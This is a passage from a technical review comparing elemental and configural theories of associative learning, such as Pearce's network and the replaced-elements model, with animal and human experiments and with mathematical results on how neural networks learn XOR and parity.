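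Rescorla and Wagner's elemental model without a unique cue also gives a response of 1/2 to A alone, because A and B share the available strength equally. If an equally noticeable unique cue is added, three cues share the strength and A produces only 1/3. A model that learns about the parts can therefore respond less to a part than a model that learns only about wholes. The response to A after AB+ training does not show which kind of learner produced it.

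Pearce's network can learn not to respond to the parts of a compound through trials on which each part appears alone and nothing follows it. On the schedule A-, B-, AB+, the units for A and B fall to −1 and the unit for AB rises to 2. A then gives −1 + 1 = 0, and AB gives 2 − ½ − ½ = 1.

Another way to meet the criterion is to reduce how much responding generalizes between similar stimuli. The standard similarity rule can be written as (*n*c / √(*n*₁*n*₂))². In 2003, Kinder and Lachnit suggested replacing the exponent 2 with an adjustable number *d*, which could vary with how easily the learner tells the stimuli apart. If *d* is 10, the response to A after AB+ training falls from 50 percent to about 3 percent. According to George, values of about 10 fit Kinder and Lachnit's results from human eyeblink conditioning. On this account, learning a compound "only as a whole" is one end of a scale,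 and changing *d* moves the same mechanism along it.

### Replaced elements

Allan Wagner and Susan Brandon's replaced-elements model keeps Rescorla and Wagner's elemental rule but uses it to adjust the strength of each active element within a stimulus. Each stimulus activates a population of small elements, and which elements it activates depends on what else is present. Some of stimulus A's elements are active whenever A appears. Others are active only when A appears without stimulus B, and a different set replaces them when B is present.

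*r* is the fraction of elements that B replaces. If *r* is 0, the model reduces to Rescorla and Wagner's original one. As *r* rises, A presented with B becomes less like A alone. The table compares each model's response in four tests, assuming that the stimuli are equally noticeable and that training continues until learning stops. The last column uses *r* = 0.5.

| Training | Test | Rescorla-Wagner | With unique cue | Pearce | Replaced elements |
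|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AB+ | A | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| A+ | AB | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A+, B+ | AB | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| A+, AB-, then B+ | AB | 2 | 1.5 | 0.67 | 0.57 |

An eyeblink experiment by Brandon, Vogel and Wagner, which George describes, bears on the first two rows. The experimenters trained three groups of rabbits with a shock near the eye that followed A, AB or ABC, then tested every group with all three signals. Adding a stimulus weakened the response, which Rescorla and Wagner's rule does not predict. Removing one weakened it more, whereas Pearce's network predicts equal losses from adding and removing. The replaced-elements model predicts the larger loss from removal, because adding B leaves a fraction 1 − *r* of the learned response and removing B leaves half of that.

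Adding one stimulus reduced the rabbits' response by 16 percent after training on A and by 18 percent after training on AB. The model predicts equal losses in these two cases, and the figures imply an *r* of just under 0.2. But other experimenters have found symmetrical losses in similar experiments, so the result is not conclusive.

The last row of the table comes from a test of whether new learning about B overwrites old learning about AB. Melchers, Shanks and Lachnit (2008), in *Stimulus coding in human associative learning*, report that animals and people still respond less to AB than to A after B has been followed by the outcome. Rescorla and Wagner's rule predicts the reverse, with or without an equally noticeable unique cue. As Melchers and colleagues point out, the unique-cue model can avoid this error only if X is so dominant that the elements hardly matter on compound trials, which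 would make it a configural model. The replaced-elements model can produce the right order if *r* exceeds about 0.27.

This flexibility requires *n*3^(*n*−1) populations of elements for *n* stimuli, which comes to 6 for two stimuli, 27 for three and 405 for five. George proposes a simpler model with one unit for each stimulus and one for each combination, or 2^*n* − 1 in all, so five stimuli need 31 units. When stimuli occur together, their own units become less active and the activity of the combination units makes up the difference. But even this model needs more than a million units for 20 stimuli, so it is hard to see how it could handle the open-ended range of compounds that UAL requires.

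### A discrimination that divides the theories

Redhead and Pearce (1995) trained pigeons on a harder version of negative patterning, in which food followed each of three stimuli alone and each pair, but not all three together (A+, B+, C+, AB+, AC+, BC+, ABC-). The theories make different predictions about which rewarded patterns the pigeons will distinguish more easily from ABC.

In Pearce's network, the similarity to ABC is 1/3 for a single stimulus and 2/3 for a pair. Pairs therefore receive more of the inhibition attached to ABC, and the animal should respond most to single stimuli, less to pairs and least to ABC. Rescorla and Wagner's rule with unique cues predicts more responding to pairs than to single stimuli during training, because the strengths of a pair's parts add up.

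Redhead and Pearce trained pigeons with patterns of coloured dots, and the pigeons responded in the order that Pearce's network predicts. Myers, Vogel and colleagues (2001) gave the same schedule to rabbits, using a sound, a visual stimulus and a touch as signals for a shock near the eye. The rabbits responded more to pairs than to single stimuli, as Rescorla and Wagner's rule predicts.

The two experiments differ in species, type of outcome and whether the stimuli belong to one sense or several. In the replaced-elements model, the conflict comes from the difference in senses, because stimuli from the same sense are assumed to interact more and so have a higher *r*. This explanation works for simpler tests, such as presenting AB after separate A+ and B+ training. But George found no value of *r* at which the model reproduces the pigeons' results on the three-stimulus task. His own model does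 so at an *r* of about 0.4 or 0.5. At 0.2, it produces the rabbits' pattern early in training and the pigeons' pattern later. Nobody appears to have trained rabbits long enough to find out whether they switch to the pigeons' pattern.

Whether Pearce's network gives the right answer depends on the choice of stimuli. In a related task, Pearce and colleagues trained pigeons on A+, B+, C+, AB-, AC-, BC-, ABC+, where food follows an odd number of stimuli. If learning is equally fast on rewarded and unrewarded trials, the network settles at 0.75 for single stimuli, 0.5 for pairs and 0.25 for ABC, so it wrongly gives ABC the lowest value even though ABC is rewarded. The squared similarity rule in effect gives the network information about single features and pairs, but this task also requires information about the triple.

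When the stimuli were three white circles that differed only in position, the pigeons failed in the same way, responding least to ABC. Pigeons trained on the same schedule with dots of three different colours solved the task. Pearce's network can also solve it if *d* is larger. A failure with one set of stimuli is therefore poor evidence that an animal cannot learn about a three-part combination.

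More experiments of this kind may not decide between the theories, because each can accommodate results that seem to contradict it. For example, Pearce's network predicts a response of 1.33 to AB after A+ and B+ training, rather than the 1 in the table, if the background is noticeable enough to count as a stimulus. Changing *r* can move the replaced-elements model towards either rival. Ghirlanda also proved in 2015 that, under conditions that existing configural models meet, a configural model can match any given elemental one, which gives reason to doubt that "elemental" and "configural" refer to separate mechanisms.

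Whether Pearce's theory or elemental theories fit better may even change within a single trial. Lachnit, Thorwart and colleagues (2013), in *Indicators of Early and Late Processing Reveal the Importance of Within-Trial-Time*, gave people the three-stimulus task and a shorter, related task, A+, BC+, ABC-. Across four experiments, measures of early processing fitted Pearce's theory, while measures of later processing fitted elemental theories. An experimenter who recorded only early or only late measures would therefore find support for only one kind of theory.

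### People switch between parts and wholes

All of these models treat stimuli the same way in every task, but people do not. In an experiment by Williams and Braker, which Melchers and colleagues describe, participants had to work out the relation between which lamps were lit and whether a machine worked. One group began with C+, D+, E-, CD+, DE-, which they could solve by giving each lamp its own value. The other began with C+, D+, E-, CD-, DE+, which they could not solve that way. Both groups then learned AX+, BX- with new lamps, and finally judged A, B and X separately.

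The first group expected the machine to work after A much more than after B, as if they had learned what each lamp did. The second group seemed to be guessing about all three lamps. They had learned that AX and BX had different outcomes, but they had learned nothing from this about A or B. Of the results in this section, the second group's is the closest to learning a compound "only as a whole, rather than separately". Both groups had the same training on AX and BX, so the difference between the groups came from their previous task.

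Melchers and colleagues tested whether the harder, configural first task simply confused participants and made any later learning worse. They measured skin conductance while participants learned negative patterning. Confusion from the configural task should have hindered this learning too, but participants who had started with a configural task learned negative patterning well, while those who had started with an elemental one had trouble. Mehta and Williams found that the first task had this effect only when participants had learned it well.

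Instructions and stimuli also affect how people learn about compounds. Participants rely more on single cues if the experimenter tells them that each cue either causes the outcome or does not. Lachnit trained people with circles that varied in size and in the angle of a line inside them, and people added up what they had learned about size and angle. With colour samples that varied in brightness and saturation, which people tend to see as one quality, they responded to a new sample according to its overall similarity to the trained ones.

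People also differ in how they learn about compound stimuli. Byrom and Murphy (2014), in *Sampling Capacity Underlies Individual Differences in Human Associative Learning*, found that participants who tended to process the overall form of a display did better on a modified negative patterning task. Participants first trained to attend to overall form also did well. *Multitask learning over shared subspaces* summarizes work by Duncan and colleagues in which most people adapted to the task, but some kept learning about whole objects when learning about features would have been more efficient.

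The same paper describes an experiment by Farashahi and colleagues in which people first learned about features and later switched to whole objects. Starting with features is practical because the learner has fewer values to estimate and sees each one's feature more often. If objects have five features that each come in four forms, a learner needs 20 values for the features but 1,024 for the objects, and it will see each object only rarely. The switch resembles the change that Durrieu and colleagues saw in fruit flies between one and five training cycles.

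Rats also switch approaches, so this flexibility does not come only from human reasoning about instructions. Alvarado and Rudy reported in 1992 that rats trained on a configural problem carried the configural approach over to a problem they would normally solve elementally. This complicates the use of compound learning as a marker, because a test of whether an animal treats a compound as a whole partly measures the effect of its recent training.

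### Kehoe's layered network

A fixed model can reproduce this switching if the theorist changes a setting between tasks, such as *r*, *d* or how noticeable the unique cues are, but the model does not explain why the setting changes. James Kehoe's 1988 layered network offers a possible explanation, because all of its learning passes through hidden units whose connections change with training. According to Melchers and colleagues, one hidden unit can come to respond only to A and B together, while another comes to respond to either of them.

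For example, two hidden units that switch on when their total input reaches 1 are enough to solve negative patterning. If the connections from A and B to the first unit each have a weight of 0.6, neither stimulus switches it on alone, but the pair does, with a total of 1.2. If the weights to the second unit are both 1.2, either stimulus switches it on. An output that subtracts the first unit from the second is then 1 for A, 1 for B and 0 for AB, as negative patterning requires. The modeler doesn't have to supply a unit for the pair, because the same kind of unit can become elemental or configural depending on its weights.

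Nestor Schmajuk and James DiCarlo combined both kinds of learning in a 1992 model. Stimuli reach the output both directly and through hidden units, and the two routes compete. When a combination predicts the outcome better than its parts do, training shifts control to the hidden units. Schmajuk and DiCarlo linked these units to the hippocampus, which is somewhat at odds with the finding that fornix damage leaves negative patterning intact in rats.

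Hidden units do not fully explain the human results either. Williams and Braker's participants carried over a way of learning from one set of lamps to another. Learning to respond to C and D together would not make a hidden unit respond to A and X, which reach the network through different inputs. Melchers and colleagues therefore note that Schmajuk's model would need further assumptions to account for the effects of earlier training with different cues. Some researchers now propose replacing these hand-built models with deep networks, partly because training can shape a deep network's features as well as its associations.

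### When both displays have the same features

Pearce's network cannot solve the structural discrimination that George and Pearce gave to pigeons, even though it has a configural unit for every pattern presented to it. Green vertical bars beside red horizontal ones activate the input units for green, red, vertical and horizontal, and so do green horizontal bars beside red vertical ones. The similarity of the two displays is therefore 4² / (4 × 4) = 1, and the network treats them as a single pattern that food sometimes follows. The configural layer cannot separate them because the input units do not record which colour goes with which orientation.

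One remedy is to replace the simple features with combined ones, such as green-vertical and red-horizontal. The displays then share no features, so the network can tell them apart easily. But learning about a red vertical line would then not carry over at all to a red horizontal line, and animals generalize more than that.

In 2001, George, Ward-Robinson and Pearce proposed adding structural input units to the simple ones. Each structural unit responds when two particular features occupy the same place. Each display now switches on six input units and shares four of them with the other display, so the similarity between the displays falls to 4² / (6 × 6), or about 0.44. If food follows the first display, its configural unit settles at about 1.25 and the other display's unit at about −0.55, which gives outputs of 1 and 0. The repaired network also accounts for the pigeons' reversed responses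 to rotated displays, because each display, when rotated, switches on the same six input units as the other.

The repair requires many extra units. Ten colours and ten orientations need 20 simple units plus 100 structural units, one for each pairing of a colour with an orientation, and every further kind of feature adds more pairs. The network could handle new combinations only if all the structural units existed in advance.

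A larger difficulty is that the modellers did not explain how a structural unit detects that two features share a place. Unlike a simple conjunction unit, a structural unit needs the locations of both features and a way to compare them. The modellers suggested synchronized activity among neurons as one possible mechanism but did not build it into the network. The repaired model therefore shows that a network can learn what bound features predict once some other process has bound them.

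Features can also be related in ways other than sharing a place. Herrnstein and colleagues trained pigeons to tell displays with a dot inside a closed loop from displays with the dot outside, a difference that units for pairs of features in the same place do not represent. The pigeons learned with difficulty and failed on new displays unlike those used in training, so they may have memorized the examples without learning what "inside" means.

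## Mathematical results on XOR, depth and gradient descent

Simple algebra shows which compound tasks need hidden units, and theorems published since 2021 describe how long gradient descent takes to learn useful ones.

### What a weighted sum cannot do

To solve XOR, a learner that compares a weighted sum with a threshold θ has to meet four conditions, where *w* is the weight of a stimulus:

- no response when nothing is present: 0 ≤ θ
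- a response to A: *w*(A) > θ
- a response to B: *w*(B) > θ
- no response to the pair: *w*(A) + *w*(B) ≤ θ

Adding the second and third conditions gives *w*(A) + *w*(B) > 2θ. Adding the first and last gives *w*(A) + *w*(B) ≤ 2θ. These cannot both be true, so no choice of weights and threshold works.

Negative patterning (A+, B+, AB-) imposes only the last three conditions, and a weighted sum can meet them. If both weights are −1 and the threshold is −1.5, A or B alone gives −1, which is above the threshold, and the pair gives −2, which is below it. But this learner also responds when nothing is present, because 0 is above −1.5. Every other solution has the same flaw, because *w*(A) + *w*(B) must be above 2θ but no higher than θ, which is possible only if θ is negative. Negative patterning is therefore equivalent to XOR only if "no stimulus, no outcome" counts as a fourth case. Experiments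 in which rats press a lever include this case between trials, but experiments with flies in a T-shaped maze do not, because both arms contain an odour, so Durrieu and colleagues needed the test with an unfamiliar odour.

A single linear threshold unit with threshold θ and one weight per stimulus also cannot solve the biconditional discrimination (AB+, CD+, AC-, BD-), because the same four weights would have to total more than 2θ across the reinforced pairs and at most 2θ across the unreinforced pairs.

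A weighted sum can solve positive patterning (A-, B-, AB+) even with the fourth case included.

Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert made limits of this kind famous in their 1969 book *Perceptrons*. They studied machines that add up weighted evidence from many detectors, each of which may cover only part of the input. They proved that such a machine can compute parity, which is whether an odd number of inputs are on, only if at least one detector covers every input. XOR is parity for two inputs. The task Pearce and colleagues gave to pigeons, in which food followed one or three stimuli but not two, is parity for three.

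Hidden units remove the limit, but they need a training method. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularized backpropagation, using XOR as one of their demonstrations. The method works backwards from the error at the output to calculate how changing each weight would affect that error.

### Two networks that solve XOR

Many modern networks use rectified units, which pass on a positive total and output zero otherwise. In symbols, *r*(*z*) = *z* if *z* is positive, and 0 if not. Let *a* and *b* be 1 when A and B are present and 0 when they are absent. Two rectified units then solve XOR with the output

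*r*(*a* + *b*) − 2*r*(*a* + *b* − 1)

| Present | *r*(*a* + *b*) | *r*(*a* + *b* − 1) | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A or B alone | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A and B | 2 | 1 | 0 |

This network counts cues. Both hidden units respond to the total, and neither registers which stimuli produced it.

A second network is the earlier example, A + B − 2*h*, with a rectified unit as *h*:

*a* + *b* − 2*r*(*a* + *b* − 1)

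The sum *a* + *b* is never negative, so *r*(*a* + *b*) equals *a* + *b*. The two networks therefore always give the same output for A and B, and no test with these stimuli can tell them apart.

New cues can distinguish the two networks. Suppose the learner has mastered A+, B+, AB- and then encounters C and D. If C and D feed the counting units as A and B do, the first network immediately responds to C and to D but not to CD. In the second network, C and D start with no link to the output, so it responds to neither. After C+ and D+ training, the second network gives a response of 2 to CD because it has no unit for that combination, whereas the first network gives 0.

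People who use the opposites rule in patterning tasks behave like the counting network. This poses a difficulty for the criterion of unlimited associative learning (UAL), because the counting network handles new compounds better even though it has learned nothing about any particular compound.

Both networks also confuse strength with number. If A appears at double strength, so that *a* is 2, the output is 0, as it is for the pair. A third network avoids this mistake:

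*r*(*a* − *b*) + *r*(*b* − *a*)

One of its hidden units responds to A without B and the other to B without A. When A is strong, the output is now 2.

### How gradient descent finds XOR

These solutions were found by working backwards from the answer, but training has to find one starting from random weights. Glasgow (2023) proved in *SGD Finds then Tunes Features in Two-Layer Neural Networks* that training can do this for a harder version of the problem. The network receives *d* inputs, each +1 or −1 with equal probability. The correct answer is "yes" if the first two inputs differ and "no" if they match, and the other inputs are irrelevant.

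No single input carries any information about the answer. The answer is "yes" half the time whether the first input is +1 or −1. A learner that adjusts a separate association for each input therefore has no signal to learn from. The network starts near a saddle point, where the error surface is almost level but slopes down in a few directions.

Chance differences between the starting weights get it moving. Consider a hidden unit that pushes the output towards "yes" and whose random weights happen to favour the first input over the second:

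1. On most examples, the irrelevant inputs determine whether the unit is on. The effects of these examples on the two relevant weights cancel out.
2. On a few examples, the irrelevant inputs nearly balance, and the first two inputs tip the unit on or off. It is then on when the first input is +1 and the second −1, and off in the opposite case.
3. The answer is "yes" on those examples, so gradient descent strengthens the bias in the weights. A bias towards matching inputs would shrink instead.
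4. A stronger bias lets the two relevant inputs tip the unit more often, so the bias grows faster.

The bias grows exponentially because each step adds an amount proportional to its current size. At the start, the relevant weights make up about 1/√*d* of a unit's total, where *d* is the number of inputs, or roughly 3 percent with 1,000 inputs. The output stays close to zero while these weights grow, so the error hardly improves. In a second phase, units whose weights are concentrated on the relevant inputs outgrow the rest, because their incoming and outgoing weights reinforce each other.

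The number of examples needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of inputs, *d*. Networks that keep their hidden units fixed and train only the output weights need on the order of *d*² examples. With 1,000 inputs, they need about 1,000 times as many, ignoring constants and logarithmic terms.

Glasgow's hidden units end up in four groups, one for each combination of the two relevant inputs. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, write out the smallest network of this form. With *x*₁ and *x*₂ as the two inputs, its output is

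½[*r*(*x*₁ − *x*₂) + *r*(*x*₂ − *x*₁) − *r*(*x*₁ + *x*₂) − *r*(−*x*₁ − *x*₂)]

Each hidden unit is active in exactly one of four cases: the first input without the second, the second without the first, both, or neither. These are conjunction units, if the absence of a stimulus counts as a feature. They resemble the configural units in Pearce's network. Pearce's model assigns a unit to each pattern, but here gradient descent also had to find the two relevant inputs.

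Glasgow's proof does not allow for stimuli that vary in strength, as real ones do. Braun and Imaizumi (2026), in *Neuron Block Dynamics for XOR Classification with Zero-Margin*, extended it to inputs that vary continuously, so many examples lie close to the border between "yes" and "no". The hidden units still form four groups, and the number of examples needed still grows roughly in proportion to *d*. The trained network is reliable away from the border but not right next to it.

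Other tasks produce less specialized hidden units. In *Make Haste Slowly* (2025), a rectified network learned a task with several contexts using units that were active across contexts, none of them specific to a single one. A network can therefore learn to treat combinations differently without having a separate unit for each combination.

### Why larger combinations take longer

Parity for *k* relevant inputs hidden among *d* is harder because no group of fewer than *k* inputs gives any information about the label. At the start of training, the gradient for each relevant weight depends on the product of the weights on the other *k* − 1 relevant inputs, each of which is about 1/√*d*. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, conclude that finding *k* inputs at once takes about *d*^(*k*−1) steps. With 100 inputs, that is about 100 steps for a pair, 10,000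 for a triple and a million for a combination of four, again ignoring constants and logarithms.

They proved this for a restricted class of problems, in two-layer networks with a modified training procedure. The general claim is still a conjecture, and *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025) describes it as one. Researchers have proved it only under some further assumptions.

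Training goes much faster if smaller combinations also predict something. Abbe, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2021), in *The staircase property*, compared two targets that a network could learn from 30 inputs of +1 or −1. One was the product of ten inputs, which is a parity problem. The other was a sum that started with one input and added longer and longer products:

*x*₁ + *x*₁*x*₂ + *x*₁*x*₂*x*₃ + … + *x*₁*x*₂…*x*₁₀

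The same five-layer network learned the sum almost perfectly but made no progress on the product alone, even though the product is the last term of the sum. When trained on the sum, the network learned the terms in order, and each term helped it learn the next.

Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2022), in *The merged-staircase property*, compared the product *z*₁*z*₂*z*₃ with the staircase *z*₁ + *z*₁*z*₂ + *z*₁*z*₂*z*₃. A method with fixed features needs at least on the order of *d*³ examples to learn either one, so the staircase's lower-order terms don't help it. A two-layer network that learns its features can learn the staircase from a number of examples proportional to *d*, but it can't learn the product alone from that few.

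The 2023 paper turned this into a general measure, the leap, which is the largest number of new inputs the learner has to find at one time. The leap is 1 for a full staircase, 2 for XOR with balanced inputs and *k* for parity of *k* inputs. In one of its simulations, the error dropped each time the network found the next group of inputs, with long plateaus between drops.

According to *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories* (2026), earlier work on parity found that gradient descent gradually strengthens the relevant inputs even while performance appears to have plateaued. Stopping training during a plateau could therefore lead to the wrong conclusion that a network can't learn the task, just as testing fruit flies after only one training cycle could.

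Progress can also be slow when the error surface has no traps. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) examines tree tensor networks, which combine inputs two at a time through a tree of small multiplication tables. For parity of *n* inputs, even a half-learned state has a downhill path, but the path is flat to order *n*/2, so with 20 inputs a step of size 0.1 would reduce the error by something like 0.1 to the power of 10.

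Changing the examples can remove much of the difficulty. *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* points out that if the training program reveals one relevant bit, parity of three inputs becomes parity of two. The order of the examples matters too. In *The Benefits of Temporal Correlations* (2026), the examples follow a random walk, so each differs slightly from the last. Changing an input flips the answer to a parity problem exactly when that input is relevant, and a suitable gradient method can use this to find the relevant inputs with a number of examples roughly proportional to *d*. Standard methods with large batches and noisy updates still face the original barrier. An animal's surroundings also change gradually, so the figures for random examples may overstate how hard large combinations are to learn in nature.

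Depth is not strictly necessary for parity. If *s* is the number of stimuli present, the three-stimulus task needs only one layer of counting units:

*r*(*s*) − 2*r*(*s* − 1) + 2*r*(*s* − 2)

This gives 1 for one stimulus, 0 for two and 1 for three, and adding more units of the same kind extends it to any number of stimuli. A deep network can instead combine pairs, then pairs of pairs, which takes *n* − 1 XOR operations in about log₂ *n* layers. Extra layers can still help a network learn in stages. *Algorithmic Separation between Constant-Depth and Logarithmic-Depth Neural Networks* (2026) extends staircases to targets with several levels of hierarchy, in a result on what training can achieve at different depths.

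### Conditioning schedules as staircases

In negative patterning, a single stimulus can predict the outcome well if stimuli are rare. With presence coded as 1 and absence as 0, XOR is *a* + *b* − 2*ab*, which has terms for A and B as well as for the pair. Suppose A and B each appear independently with probability *p*. The outcome then occurs on a fraction 1 − *p* of trials with A and a fraction *p* of trials without A. If *p* is 0.5, as in Glasgow's version, these fractions are equal and A alone does not predict the outcome. If *p* is 0.1, they are 0.9 and 0.1, so A is an excellent predictor.

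*Low-dimensional Functions are Efficiently Learnable under Randomly Biased Distributions* (2025) shows more generally that most functions of a few inputs have a leap of 1 once the inputs are unbalanced. Inputs in a conditioning session are very unbalanced, because most of the time neither stimulus is present. A network can therefore learn about A and B individually first and then learn the pair as an exception, much as rats do.

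The biconditional discrimination lacks this first step, so the network has to find two relevant inputs at once. This suggests that negative patterning should be easier, as Harris and colleagues found in rats. But the theorems describe how training time grows as the number of irrelevant inputs becomes large, and an experiment with four stimuli has few of them.

Single cues can also interfere with learning a combination. LaBonte and Muthukumar added a third relevant input to XOR, one that agrees with the correct answer on most examples. A network trained by gradient descent learns this shortcut first, and exponentially fast. Once the shortcut predicts most answers, the remaining errors are too small to drive much learning about the combination. If exceptions, the examples where the shortcut is wrong, are rare enough, the trained network almost always follows the shortcut and so gets almost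 every exception wrong. This happens even with enough examples to learn XOR if the shortcut were absent. If exceptions make up a fixed share of the examples, they have preliminary evidence that the network eventually learns XOR as well, in a separate set of hidden units, without forgetting the shortcut.

Conditioning researchers call a similar effect overshadowing, in which a strong cue reduces learning about a weaker one that accompanies it. This matters for the 2016 version of the UAL criterion, under which an animal must learn a compound "only as a whole". Natural compounds often have a part that predicts well by itself, such as a wasp's stripes. A network trained by gradient descent would probably learn about the stripes first and might never learn about the whole wasp.

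### Fixed features and new compounds

The difference between fixed and learned hidden units also affects compounds that never occurred in training. A network with enough random, fixed hidden units can learn any set of training compounds, including those in the biconditional task. But its response to a new compound depends only on how similar that compound is to each of the old ones:

*f*(new) = Σ *cᵢ* *K*(new, *i*)

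Here *K* is the similarity between the new compound and training compound *i*, and *cᵢ* is a number set by training. Statisticians call *K* a kernel and such learners kernel models. Very wide networks behave almost like kernel models even when gradient descent adjusts all their weights, because each weight barely moves.

Suppose every compound has one colour and one shape, and similarity depends only on how many of these two features match. Let *K*₀ be the similarity with no matches and *K*₁ the similarity with one. A new compound never matches an old one on both features, so

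*f*(new) = *K*₀ × (sum of all the *cᵢ*) + (*K*₁ − *K*₀) × (sum for the same colour + sum for the same shape)

The first term is constant, the second depends on the colour, and the third depends on the shape. The network therefore treats a new compound as the sum of its parts, no matter how configural the training task was.

Lippl and Stachenfeld (2024), in *When does compositional structure yield compositional generalization?*, prove the general version. A kernel model whose similarities depend only on the number of matching components responds to a new compound by adding up a value for each component and for each smaller combination that occurred in training. They call this "conjunction-wise additivity". With three or more components, it allows some useful generalization. For example, the context might determine which of two features gives the answer. A kernel model can in principle generalize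 this rule to new triples of a context and two features, because each context has already appeared with each feature in training.

Pearce's network is a kernel model of this kind when every display has the same number of features, since its output is a sum of strengths multiplied by similarities. Suppose food follows a red square but not a red circle or a green square. The strengths of the configural units settle at about 1.14 for the red square and −0.29 for each of the others. A green circle shares one feature with each of the two unrewarded displays, so it activates each of their units to 0.25 and gets a response of about −0.14, whereas a learner that had learned XOR as a rule would expect food. Pearce's theory, the best-known configural theory of animal learning, therefore makes an elemental prediction for new two-part compounds.

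A learner who has seen the three displays need not conclude that the green circle means food, so Lippl and Stachenfeld also used transitive equivalence, a task with a definite answer. Six items are divided into two hidden groups, and the learner judges whether two items belong to the same group. If A goes with B and B with C, then A goes with C. A sum of one value per item cannot represent "same group", for the same reason that it cannot solve the biconditional task, so kernel models fail on new pairs.

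In an earlier version of the paper, Lippl and Stachenfeld found that networks that learn their features can succeed. When rectified networks started with small weights, training made each hidden unit weight items in the same group equally. A unit that had learned from A with B and B with C therefore also responded correctly to A with C. Networks trained on images of paired digits did not generalize to new pairs when the digits were next to each other, but did better as the gap increased.

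As the number of layers of fixed random units grows, by contrast, the similarity between two compounds comes to depend almost entirely on whether they match completely. Raising the exponent *d* in Pearce's similarity rule has much the same effect. The network becomes more configural, but less of what it learns carries over from one compound to another.

Lippl and Stachenfeld calculated this loss for a task in which each item has a hidden value and the correct answer is the sum of two values. The network's answers for new pairs are too small by the factor

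*m* = *ps* / (1 + (*p* − 2)*s*)

where *p* is the number of items that appeared with every other item in training, and *s* is the share of similarity that comes from one matching item. If the network represents only single items, *s* is ½ and *m* is 1, so there is no loss. If *s* is ¼ and *p* is 3, *m* is 0.6, and a new pair worth 5 gets an answer of 3. Lippl and Stachenfeld call this the memorization leak, because the network has stored part of the answer under whole pairs that will not occur again.

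A network with fixed features can still learn about a new compound once training on it begins. UAL requires only that an animal can learn about novel compounds, not that it responds correctly to them before training. Fixed features are therefore enough to meet the criterion as worded, although a network that learns features can make much better use of what it has already learned.

### Displays that contain the same features

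Learned features cannot help if the input leaves out information the task requires. Pearce's original network failed George and Pearce's structural discrimination because it received the same list of features for both displays, and any other network that receives only such a list will fail too.

Identical inputs produce identical activity in every layer, and therefore identical outputs. If the displays are equally frequent, the network cannot be right more than half the time, regardless of its depth, size or amount of training.

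Coding each feature by its location supplies the missing information. Counterbalancing the positions rules out shortcuts such as "vertical on the left":

| Left | Right | Food |
|---|---|---|
| green vertical | red horizontal | yes |
| red horizontal | green vertical | yes |
| green horizontal | red vertical | no |
| red vertical | green horizontal | no |

As with the balanced three-colour displays, no weighted sum can separate the rewarded displays from the others. But the left side alone determines whether food follows. Food follows if the bars there are green and vertical or red and horizontal, but not otherwise. This is XOR of colour and orientation on the left side, with the answers reversed.

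Let *g* be 1 for green and 0 for red, and let *v* be 1 for vertical and 0 for horizontal. Two hidden units with inputs from the left side are enough:

*r*(*g* + *v* − 1) + *r*(1 − *g* − *v*)

The first unit responds only to green vertical bars and the second only to red horizontal ones.

Pearce's repaired network left open how a unit could detect that two features share a place. A simple answer is to take all of a unit's inputs from one place, so that the features that switch it on must share that place. Convolutional networks, which are common in image recognition, repeat the same small set of weights across the image, so what they learn at one place applies everywhere. They can then discard location by checking whether any copy of a unit is on. To keep track of which features were paired, a network must combine features before discarding location; otherwise it is left with only a list of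 features. Even then, it can confuse pairings if two objects fall within the area that one unit covers.

### The number of possible compounds

Having a conjunction unit for every compound is practical in a laboratory task but not in general. Suppose stimuli vary along ten dimensions, such as colour, shape and texture, and each dimension has ten possible values. There are then 100 single values, 4,500 pairs of values (45 pairs of dimensions, each with 10 × 10 combinations) and 120,000 triples. A full compound has a value on every dimension, so there are 10¹⁰, or 10 billion, full compounds.

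A network could easily have 4,500 units that each respond to a pair of features, but no weighted sum of their outputs can solve parity for three features. Larger combinations need units that take more inputs, or more layers.

At one per second, it would take about 317 years to encounter all the full compounds. An animal needs to store only the ones it learns about, and Pearce's network likewise adds units only with experience. The number of compounds is a reason not to build every unit in advance, but animals or networks may still form them when needed.

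Hidden units can also represent compounds jointly, through their pattern of activity. Thirty-four on-off units have more than 17 billion possible patterns, enough to give every full compound a different one. But a different pattern for each compound does not guarantee that the network can learn an arbitrary value for each. If the hidden units stay fixed, an output that is a weighted sum of the activity of *N* hidden units has only *N* weights to adjust, so it can match freely chosen values for at most *N* compounds. The values of all the others then follow from those, and may be wrong.

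## Experiments that train networks on compound-cue tasks

Most psychological models of compound learning are given the units they need. Rescorla and Wagner's model has a unique cue for a pair of stimuli, and Pearce's network adds a new unit for every new pattern. Some researchers have instead trained larger networks on pictures or long streams of cues, where the network has to learn the useful combinations itself. Their experiments cover only a few of the tasks used with animals, mainly versions of patterning.

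### A proposal to replace hand-built units

*Associative learning should go deep* (Mondragón, Alonso and Kokkola, 2017) criticized both elemental and configural theories for explaining negative patterning (A+, B+, AB-) with a unit that the theorist added for that purpose. Adding hidden layers does not help much if the theorist still chooses the inputs by hand.

One proposal is to use convolutional networks, which apply the same sets of weights, called filters, repeatedly across raw sensory input. Similar inputs produce similar activity in such a network. It could therefore learn which features two stimuli share and which are unique to each, a distinction that is built into older models.

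Mondragón and colleagues sketched how a network of this kind might learn negative patterning:

1. The filters extract the features that A and B share and the features that only one of them has.
2. A and B each come to predict the outcome, so the network wrongly expects it after AB as well.
3. The large error on AB trials makes the network form a node for the unique features of A and B together.
4. The shared features strengthen their link to the outcome, while the unique features come to inhibit it.

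They reported no simulation, but arithmetic shows the last step can work. If the shared features have a weight of 2 and the unique features of A and of B have a weight of −1 each, then A alone gives 2 − 1 = 1, B alone gives the same, and AB gives 2 − 1 − 1 = 0.

This depends on the shared features counting only once when both stimuli are present. If A and B each contribute a copy, as they would in a layer that adds up activity, AB gives 4 − 2 = 2 and the network fails. A layer that takes the maximum over the whole image would count the shared features once. The solution still contains a nonlinear step, which is now in how the network detects shared features.

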